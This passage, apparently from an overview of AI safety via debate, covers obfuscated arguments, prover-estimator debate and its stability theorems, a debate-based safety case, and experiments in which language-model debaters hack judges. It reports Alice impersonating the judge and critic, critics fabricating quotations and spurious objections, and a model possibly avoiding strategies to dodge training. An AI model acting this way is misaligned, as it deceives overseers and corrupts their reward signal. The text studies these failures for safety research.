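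A reader of the post objected that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know. The copy would then have made no false claim, and the arguer in the main debate could still insist that it knew the answer. One of the post's authors replied that such refusals would count as evidence only if the planted problems were provably similar in difficulty to the disputed one, and that they did not know how to define this similarity usefully. The author also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, probably prover-estimator debate, which appeared the following year.

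Another comment under the post suggested identifying when obfuscation is possible at all. Spreading the error over many leaves is easy when denying that a number has factors but may be hard for other claims. One could try to build an obfuscated argument against a correct primality test and, if that proved difficult, ask why. With a general account of such cases, a judge would know when an opponent's failure to point out a flaw is good evidence that there is none, but these remain suggestions.

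### Trusting what a model has learned

The other option Barnes and Christiano saw was to trust what a model has learned from data instead of checking it through debate. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano first called "learning the prior", is meant to make this possible. A prior is the set of assumptions a learner brings to the data.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains that ordinary training can use only questions that people can answer, but developers want to use the model on questions that people can't. How the model generalises from the first kind of question to the second depends on assumptions built into the network and its training, which nobody chose for being reasonable. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks the problem is that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior".

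His alternative puts a readable set of rules, called z, between the data and the new questions. Given past questions x_i with known answers y_i, the method searches for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y_i | x_i, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find z before they look at the data. The second measures how well people who accept z would predict the known answers. Models trained to imitate these human judgements make the calculation practical. Once the search has found a good z, people use it to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. The answers therefore come from the rules in z, whereas an explanation that a model wrote afterwards to please its readers would not have produced them.

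Suppose that two sets of physics rules compete over 1,000 past problems. One consists of sensible advice and leads people to give each correct answer a probability of 90 per cent. The other adds some strange rules about how textbooks number their problems, and reaches 91 per cent. The strange set fits the data better by

1,000 × ln(0.91 / 0.90) ≈ 11 nats,

so the sensible set wins only if people judge it to be more than about 63,000 times as plausible. If they do, the model will not carry the textbook pattern over to problems where it no longer holds.

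The honest debater could then cite a rule in z against a certain style of argument without having to find the flaw in the argument.

The main objection is that people can't make the judgements the method needs. They are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, and z would contain a huge number of claims that affect one another's plausibility. Nobody can compare two such texts and reliably say that one is 63,000 times as plausible as the other. A partial answer is to ask people only whether a small change makes z more or less plausible, and to give them AI assistance. But if that assistance is a debate about a text too long to read, a few false claims could be as hard to find in z as in any other long argument.

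A readable text might also leave out much of what a large network knows, and a developer would then be tempted to use the network's own answers. According to a comment under *notes on learning the prior*, one way the idea might still be safe is if developers had a reliable method of getting a model to report what it knows and could stop it from acting on anything outside the readable text. The overview says that "some details still needed working out" would be an understatement.

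Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to verify computations that use knowledge stored in data. Besides robust computations, they consider ones that query a source whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which they describe as a first step towards sources that a simple machine learning model could learn. The arguer commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with them. The judge then checks the questions against the answers at a single random point, using one query to the source. Because different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, this is enough to catch a false answer, even if the computation depends on every answer. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone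 the judge trusts would still have to process the whole database. No comparable polynomial is known for human judgement.

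## Would it help to make the arguer point to the error?

In ordinary debate, the side that doubts an argument has to find the flaw in it. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, moves this burden to the side that makes the argument. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true, so it can report that an argument fails without knowing where the flaw is. The prover must then say which probability is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low.

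This is still a form of consistency enforcement, but it applies to the doubter. Each round compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities it then gives the claim's parts, and the prover gains from any mismatch it predicted. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem. The correction changed the condition an argument has to meet, and so which arguments the method can help with.

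### One round

Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true. Each subclaim depends on three smaller ones in the same way, and so on down four levels. This tree has width q = 3, depth d = 4 and 3^4 = 81 leaves.

The prover first says whether the top claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. Say the prover answers "true" and the estimator answers 20 per cent. The judge draws "true" or "false" at random using the estimator's probability, and makes a small opening payment to the prover if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

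1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into three subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^3 = 8 possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The judge draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. The result m is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
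5. The prover receives w · a · (m − p). Here w is the weight of the round, p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p.

Suppose the estimator's eight new probabilities make it 70 per cent likely that at least two subclaims are true, although it had just given the claim 20 per cent. A prover that said "too low" then receives, on average,

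w × (0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.5w,

which is the weight times the gap between 70 and 20 per cent. A prover that said "too high" loses the same amount. The prover makes this call before it sees the new probabilities, so it has to predict which way the estimator will move.

After four splits the debate reaches a leaf, which a person judges, and that judgement replaces m. If the leaf concerns a piece of evidence, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate has to supply it. This keeps part of cross-examination, since the prover can't invent evidence to suit the path the debate took.

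The weight doubles from one stage to the next in this example:

| Stage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening payment | 1/32 |
| First split | 1/16 |
| Second split | 1/8 |
| Third split | 1/4 |
| Fourth split | 1/2 |
| Human judgement | 1 |

### The flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's logic tree shows what the new rules change. The dishonest prover again defends a false statement F with a tree of 1,024 leaves, one of which is false.

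The estimator correctly gives F a probability of 0. After the first split, it assigns all the probability to exactly one of the two subclaims being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every combination the judge can draw then makes F false, which agrees with the estimator's first answer, so the prover gains nothing. The estimator divides the probability of error the same way at each later split, so it gives the subclaim the prover picks a 1 in 2 chance of being false after the first split, 1 in 4 after the second, and 1 in 1,024 at the leaf.

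The leaf is almost certainly true, so the prover does best to call the estimator's probability too low. It gains 1/1,024 when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when the leaf is false. Its average gain from the last stage is

(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0.

If a claim in a tree that splits each claim into q parts has one hidden flaw, the estimator would give each part a 1/q chance of being false, so it never has to choose a branch. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't tell which of these probabilities to challenge.

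Conditional probabilities did not help the honest side earlier, because they made it certain about the whole argument without giving it a step to attack. The estimator needs the same kind of information here. If it treated 1,024 steps as independent and gave each a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, it would imply that the argument holds with a probability of about 37 per cent. The prover could then exploit the mismatch between that figure and the estimator's probability of 0 for the whole argument. If the estimator instead gives probabilities to combinations of subclaims, it can rule out all of them being true.

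The method depends on the two sides knowing the same things. Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post that presented the first version, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. The prover could then steer towards subclaims it knows to be true, object that the estimator doubts them too much, and win each time. Irving replied that the theory gives both sides the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. He expected a stronger or very different prover to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

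### How much an argument may depend on its parts

An estimator can also use thinly spread doubt dishonestly, against a sound argument. It could deny a true claim while giving each of the claim's many parts a probability only slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a condition called stability.

Take the correct answers to all the subclaims of a claim, and replace them with random answers, each of which differs from the correct one with a probability of at most ε. The claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of choosing the random answers, the probability that the claim's own answer changes is at most ρε. In symbols, with z for the correct answers, z′ for the random ones and M for the rule that combines them,

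P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

A small ρ means that small errors about the parts can have only a small effect on the whole.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug. Suppose there are 60 trials, and 40 of them really show that it works. The drug loses its majority only if at least 10 of those 40 are rejected. The way to overturn the result with the fewest errors is to pick 10 of the 40 at random and declare them flawed. Each of the 40 is then wrongly rejected with probability 1/4, but the conclusion changes with probability 1, which is four times as high, so ρ = 4. If every trial has at most a 1 per cent chance of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

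Since the July 2026 correction, stability limits the effect of small changes in the subclaims' marginal probabilities, instead of conditional ones as it did before. A subclaim's conditional probability is its probability given the answers to some of the other subclaims, and its marginal probability is its probability without assuming any of those answers. Marginal probabilities are the ones that matter in the game, because the estimator carries them into the next round and the prover can challenge them.

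This makes stability harder to achieve. If each of the 40 good trials had at most a 1 per cent chance of being misjudged, whatever had happened to the earlier ones, the chance of misjudging 10 or more would be below one in 100 billion. With marginal probabilities, the estimator may instead assign a 4 per cent chance to 10 trials sharing a fatal flaw and a 96 per cent chance to nothing being wrong. Each trial still has only a 1 per cent chance of being bad, but the majority fails 4 per cent of the time.

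It also weakens a hope that Brown-Cohen and Irving offered in 2025. They reported a proof that an argument has a stable version whenever its basic claims rest on enough independent evidence. The construction follows John von Neumann's method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by majority vote. If three true pieces of evidence each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being misjudged, their majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if the estimator has to match only the 1 per cent error rates, and not the independence, it can put the majority's error as high as 1.5 per cent by treating the errors as always occurring in pairs, which is worse than relying on a single piece of evidence. A prover that relies on independence therefore needs some further way to make the estimator treat the evidence as independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already asked whether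 a human judge could tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected Theorem 6.1 has a completeness part and a soundness part. V is the prover's total payoff, A(x) is the prover's answer to a question x, and L(x) is the correct answer.

Completeness needs two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim it might raise, and its argument must be ρ-stable at every point the debate might visit. It can then guarantee itself an average payoff of

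E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, even one with unlimited computation. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

Soundness needs neither condition. For every prover strategy there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff over the questions to

E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error margin that can be as small as one likes if the estimator is large enough. Its size, measured as the number of gates in a circuit, is

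O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²).

Here n is the length of the question in bits, and each gate may consult the prover's own strategy.

The majority tree above has ρ = 2 because, in the worst case, only two of the three subclaims are true and reversing either one changes the result. With d = 4, an honest prover can expect at least 1/32 of a point, or about 0.031. A prover that is right on 70 per cent of questions can be held to 0.7/32 + η, or about 0.022 + η. So the honest prover does better as long as η is less than about 0.009.

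Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this difference to prove a second theorem, about Stackelberg equilibria. In these, one player commits to a strategy first, expecting the other to choose its best reply, and can't gain by committing to a different one. If the prover commits first and both conditions hold on nearly all questions, its answers at equilibrium are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error tolerance. The theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1).

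### Why honesty pays for the prover

The completeness proof follows the estimator's error down the tree. Let e₀ be the error in the estimator's probability for the top claim, e₁ the largest error in its probabilities for the subclaims after the first split, and so on down to e₄ at the leaves. The honest prover always names the right direction and picks the subclaim with the largest error.

By being wrong about the top claim, the estimator reduces the opening payment by e₀/32. But stability with ρ = 2 means that errors of e₁ in the subclaims can shift the implied answer for the claim by at most 2e₁. If that does not cover e₀, the prover collects the difference at a weight of 1/16. The same happens at each later stage, and at the leaf the human judgement exposes whatever error is left. The prover therefore collects at least

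(e₀ − 2e₁)/16 + (e₁ − 2e₂)/8 + (e₂ − 2e₃)/4 + (e₃ − 2e₄)/2 + e₄ = e₀/16.

All the later errors cancel. The estimator saved e₀/32 at the start and lost at least e₀/16 afterwards, so its best policy is to estimate the top claim correctly and give the honest prover 1/32.

To see why the weights have to rise, suppose an estimator hides its error as well as it can. It gives a true claim a probability of 0, then is wrong by 1/2 about the subclaims it doubts, and by 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 further down. Its answers are perfectly consistent from one round to the next, so the prover gains nothing on average from any of the four splits. At the leaf, the estimator is still wrong by 1/16, and it loses that amount at full weight when the human judges the leaf. If every stage had the same weight as the opening payment, the estimator would save far more by denying the claim than it lost at the end.

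### Why an estimator can resist a dishonest prover

For soundness, the estimator can't rely on knowing the answers, because the prover may have chosen subclaims that neither side can settle. It only needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. That is, no test built from a few calls to the prover's strategy can distinguish, on average over the questions, between a set of answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities and the set of true answers.

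The proof constructs these probabilities by repeated correction:

1. Begin with a uniform guess, which gives each of the 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that separates the guess from the truth by at least a small amount δ.
3. Shift the probabilities in the direction that the test indicates, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no such test remains.

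This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits the number of corrections here to 9 × 2^q/δ². With q = 3 and δ = 0.01, that is 720,000. Each correction becomes a small part of the estimator's circuit.

Once the estimator has such probabilities, the prover can gain little in any round. The prover is paid for predicting the difference between the estimator's old probability for a claim and the result its new probabilities imply. Replacing the new probabilities with the truth changes the average payment by less than δ, because the prover can't distinguish them. The prover can then earn at most δ on average by predicting the difference between the old probability and the truth. Its average reward per round is therefore below 2δ. The only other payment is the opening one, which the prover receives against these probabilities about as often as its answer is correct.

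The estimator's circuit can be expensive. To guarantee that 95 per cent of the answers in the example are correct, the second theorem needs ε = 0.01, so η is about 0.0003. The size bound is then

3 × 2^9 × n × 4² / η² ≈ 250 billion × n,

up to a constant factor. The tree has only 81 leaves. Going one level deeper multiplies the number of leaves by q = 3, but it multiplies the bound by at least ρ² = 4, so with these values a deeper tree does not help. By this measure, the proven bound can beat a search of the whole tree only if q is larger than ρ², and then only for deep trees. It is an upper bound, so a much smaller estimator may exist.

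The saving is clearer in the number of debates. In ordinary debate, random guessing needs about q^d debates to expose a single hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their game gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d. In the example, q^d is 81 and ρ^d is 16, and a person judges one leaf in each debate.

### Arguments that need every step

The saving disappears if a claim needs all of its subclaims. This is clearest from fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that Brown-Cohen and colleagues show to be equivalent to ρ. A block of answers is sensitive if reversing all of them changes the result. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines fractional block sensitivity as the largest total weight the sensitive blocks can have when the blocks containing any given answer have a combined weight of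 at most 1.

Suppose a claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are, and all of them are true. Reversing the answer to any one subclaim makes the claim false, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 makes a total of q. No other weighting can have a higher total, since every block contains at least one subclaim and the blocks containing any given subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. So ρ = q.

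The estimator assumes that exactly one of the q subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Its probabilities are then off by only 1/q for each subclaim but completely wrong for the claim. An honest estimator gives the same answer to an obfuscated argument.

With ρ = q, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls to 1/q^(d+1), and the number of debates needed for a training signal grows as q^d, the number of leaves. If the example tree needed all three subclaims at every split, the payoff would be 1/243 instead of 1/32, and ρ^d would be 81. For an honest argument as large as the logic tree, with two subclaims per split and ten levels, the payoff is 1/2,048. With a million leaves, it is about one in two million. A dishonest prover with a hidden flaw would receive about zero, so the honest prover still does better, but by too little to be much use in training.

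A step-by-step proof has this structure, and so did the honest physics arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. A prover that knows the right answer but has only an argument of this kind may never be rewarded enough to make it worth giving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the answer. They suggest that provers write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

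Li and colleagues think it is natural to reject the rest, and that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and collapses if one of those judgements is wrong. This is reasonable advice for a literature review, but it helps less with a long contract or a large program, where one mistake can decide the outcome and computer-checkable proof may not be feasible.

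### Choosing a subclaim by lottery

The successor protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of stable arguments without asking the arguer to point to an error. The arguer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If its opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, the arguer loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it can calculate from the combining rule and the arguer's answers, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

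If the arguer's claim is false, this lottery has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false answer. Suppose a claim needs a majority of three subclaims, and the arguer says that exactly two are true. The opponent picks each of those two half the time, and at least one must be false if the claim is, so the chance is at least 1/2. Over d levels, the opponent reaches a lie at a leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For the four-level majority tree this bound is 1/16, and 47 runs give about a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. If each claim in the tree instead needed all three subclaims to be true, the bound would be 1/81, and the same chance of catching the lie would take 242 runs, about three times the number of leaves.

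This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. First, its guarantee holds for each question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over a range of questions. Second, following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces, possibly in a complicated way, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable.

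If the best way to break down a question has a sensitivity of ρ at every step, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box provably needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim with a fixed probability. So for arguments that need every step, no rule about who points to what will beat searching the tree unless it assumes more about how people judge. This result deserves some caution because it is very new, and the main theorem about prover-estimator debate stood for about a year before it was corrected.

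### Finding the estimator

Theorem 6.1 shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one. Nobody could run the gradient descent in the proof, because each correction compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof uses the procedure only to show that the resulting estimator would be small.

Real training would have to learn something similar from wins and losses. Since the prover leads and the estimator replies, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover learns against a near-best reply. They also suggest getting the estimator's probabilities by sampling a language model repeatedly or by using its next-word probabilities. These measures may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that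 trained agents settled into degenerate strategies instead of the intended equilibrium.

Errors by the human judge are another difficulty. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, imagined people who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. A prover could choose its wording so that their judgements contradict one another. The estimator could then either predict those judgements and be inconsistent, or be consistent and disagree with the judge. The prover would benefit either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, and one that arises before the choice of debate protocol.

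### Did the result change minds about obfuscation?

Barnes wrote in a comment on the post that the technical work had really impressed her, but she did not think it "should be a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem" for methods that break claims down recursively. She found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments need only threaten completeness, in which case most other people who knew about the problem should still update. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem and did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

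The theorem partly supports both of them. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for a hidden flaw without anyone having to recognise it, and it still rewards honest provers whose arguments are stable. That is progress on the problem as Pfau described it. But it hardly helps the honest side when its argument is long and fails if any step fails, which is the kind of argument Barnes had in mind.

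Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, answered that the definition as she understood it ruled out any structure in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it admits such a proof with ρ = q, but that value of ρ eliminates the saving. Irving added that the prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims. Otherwise, one could encode any problem as a polynomial, which spreads the evidence over many values and makes the argument stable, but leaves the prover with questions it can't answer.

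In her first comment, Barnes described two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscation rarely matters in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest side in her own experiments might have lost partly through poor tactics, and could have drawn on more independent lines of evidence. The other hope is a protocol that can detect when debaters would easily see which branch contained a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, debaters can use mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a lemma is right, but they have no comparable way to tell where a factor lies. Such a protocol could accept some large, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate cannot.

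Irving agreed with her assessment and said most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. To test whether stable arguments are common, Pfau proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in this case.

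### A safety case that relies on the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, May 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The sketch appeared a month before the prover-estimator debate paper and describes that protocol as forthcoming.

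Four claims make up the argument:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting is one in which a few errors can't cause a disaster.

The first two claims rely on the protocol. For the first, the developer needs a proof that suitable debaters exist and that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. For the second, the developer needs a proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as expanding the whole argument tree and having people judge every branch, which is impossible in practice. Theorem 6.1 and the equilibrium theorem are results of roughly this kind, assuming stability. They bound only the average error rate, not the error in any single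 answer, which is one reason the sketch needs the fourth claim.

Buhl and her co-authors expect the protocol to return no answer to an unstable question, which would make it less useful but no less safe. The theorem supports a weaker claim. Without stability, a prover's average payoff may fall below the level honest provers can reach, and developers could notice this and conclude that training had failed. But they could not tell from an average over many questions which answers to withhold.

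They left other parts of the argument open too. They did not know whether ordinary training would reach the equilibrium in a realistic time, or how to make sure that a model was not avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. They did not yet have evidence that the relevant research questions have stable arguments. They judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

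The sketch also doesn't address the problem that led Barnes and her colleagues to cross-examination, which is that a prover might define a term differently from one subclaim to the next. Buhl and her co-authors note that cross-examination penalizes this but prover-estimator debate does not. A person who saw only one of the subclaims might well call it true, as in the iceberg debate, and an estimator that had rightly doubted the argument would then lose points. Buhl and her co-authors hope a future protocol can combine the two methods.

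## Do debates between language models show the problem?

Debates between language models have not yet shown whether obfuscated arguments matter in practice, because researchers have mostly studied arguments short enough for a critic to check in full. As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a flaw at a known place in a long argument and measured whether a debater could find it. Recent experiments do show judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

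### Judge hacking and obfuscation

In judge hacking, a debater persuades the judge for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as confident language or length. The opponent may know exactly what is wrong, say so, and still lose. Against an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't point to a specific flaw, so it would usually lose even if the judge judged every leaf correctly.

A judge can accept a wrong answer because of judge hacking or because the opponent couldn't find the flaw in the argument. An experiment can tell these problems apart only if it also records whether the opponent located the error. They need different fixes, since a better judge reduces judge hacking without helping the opponent find a hidden flaw. More computation may help with that search, but it won't make the judge less gullible.

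*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured judge hacking by itself. Language models argued over the culprit in four detective stories, and the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to use extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring on early information. They varied whether the side accusing the true culprit or its opponent used the tactic, and kept the facts of the story the same. Among 369 human judges, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Both debaters had the whole story, which was short, so the result is not evidence about obfuscation.

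### Training with a critic

Most earlier experiments with language models tested whether a debate helps a weaker judge choose the right answer. The gains were clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train the debaters. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.

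Researchers at Google DeepMind had one Gemini model play two roles. It wrote a solution to a competition maths problem as Alice and a critique of that solution as Bob. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent when she trained with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with Bob's critiques, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and rewarding correct answers directly. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and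 about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs, his critiques kept getting longer and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Even with this limit, when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts.

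This experiment was unlikely to reveal an obfuscated argument. Bob could reread Alice's whole solution and reason privately at any length before writing his critique. The debate consisted of one critique and at most one reply, with no recursion or cross-examination. The judge ruled on the final answer, so a flawed argument that reached the right answer counted as correct. The researchers measured Alice's accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, but not whether Bob identified the step where a wrong solution failed.

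In a side experiment closer to the question, they trained Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the correct answers. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A debater that can tell that a solution is wrong but can't show the judge why is in the same position as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues suggest instead that Bob improved slowly because the judge was stubborn or gave noisy rewards. Asking Bob which step fails and comparing the answer with the real error would help decide between the two explanations.

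In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the word limit may also keep Bob from making substantive criticisms, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. A critic that has found a flaw but has no room to explain it would lose in the same way as one that has found nothing.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, usually with clumsy leaps in her reasoning. As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, which the researchers think was the easier way to win. This is mildly encouraging, but Alice could learn to solve these problems. On a question she could not answer, a long and plausible wrong argument might be her best option.

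Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model in a similar game on an easier set of maths problems. The model's solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the version with more turns, the critic would first call a solution correct, then call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The dishonest critic was thus beating sound arguments, but it did so by inventing faults that the judge believed, which is judge hacking. Before training began, the model could already solve most of the problems and recognise most wrong solutions, so few errors were too hard for it to find.

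### Choosing the best of many critiques

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how to supervise capable AI systems, imitated training by selecting from many sampled outputs. For example, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques stands in for training a critic. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost about $500. A weaker Qwen model then scored the results. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean.

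On the programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed this. Picking a stronger critique made almost no further difference on average, although the samples were too noisy to rule out a small effect. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs.

Individual questions are more informative than the averages. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, because the critic found an input on which the program seemed to fail. One of these programs had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Its formula matched the one sample answer but was wrong in general. Two critiques used the same small case, a centre with two points attached. One gave the answer as 6 moves, which agreed with the formula, and the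 judge still gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. The other gave 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

The true average is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point and then four more on average to reach the other. The winning critic picked an input on which the program does fail but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge accepted the critique. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would count this as a success for the critic and miss the error.

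On another problem, the program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given amount of work. It used a search that is reliable only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The critic correctly suspected this search, but even the strongest critique failed to produce a case where it went wrong.

This has a counterexample with small numbers, although it looks like obfuscation. Suppose there are three units of work. A large machine handles two units and costs 3, and a small one handles one unit and costs 1. Buying 0, 1, 2 or 3 small machines, and enough large ones to do the rest, costs 6, 4, 5 or 3 respectively. The program compares 4 with 5, rules out buying three small machines, and returns 4 when the right answer is 3.

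The critic had therefore found the faulty step and lacked only a demonstration that it was wrong. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the critic had to look for errors while writing its critique. A critic that could run the program on small inputs would probably have found this error in seconds. A flaw counts as obfuscated only if a critic would miss it even with all the computation it could feasibly use, and one failed search is not enough to show that.

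### When a critic knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, without training any of the models. A proposer wrote an answer, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and both could then add rebuttals. The judge decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, some judges saw only the answer, and others saw the answer with the proposer's defence of it.

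The same researchers then added maths problems. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the following scores. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
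| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The researchers report gains from debate in five of eight pairings, but they compare it with the proposer's one-sided defence, which often misled the judge. Debate raised the score by more than 0.02 in only four pairings when compared with showing the judge the answer alone.

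In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Debate did not help with the gpt-oss models on code. When the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Rebuttals made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

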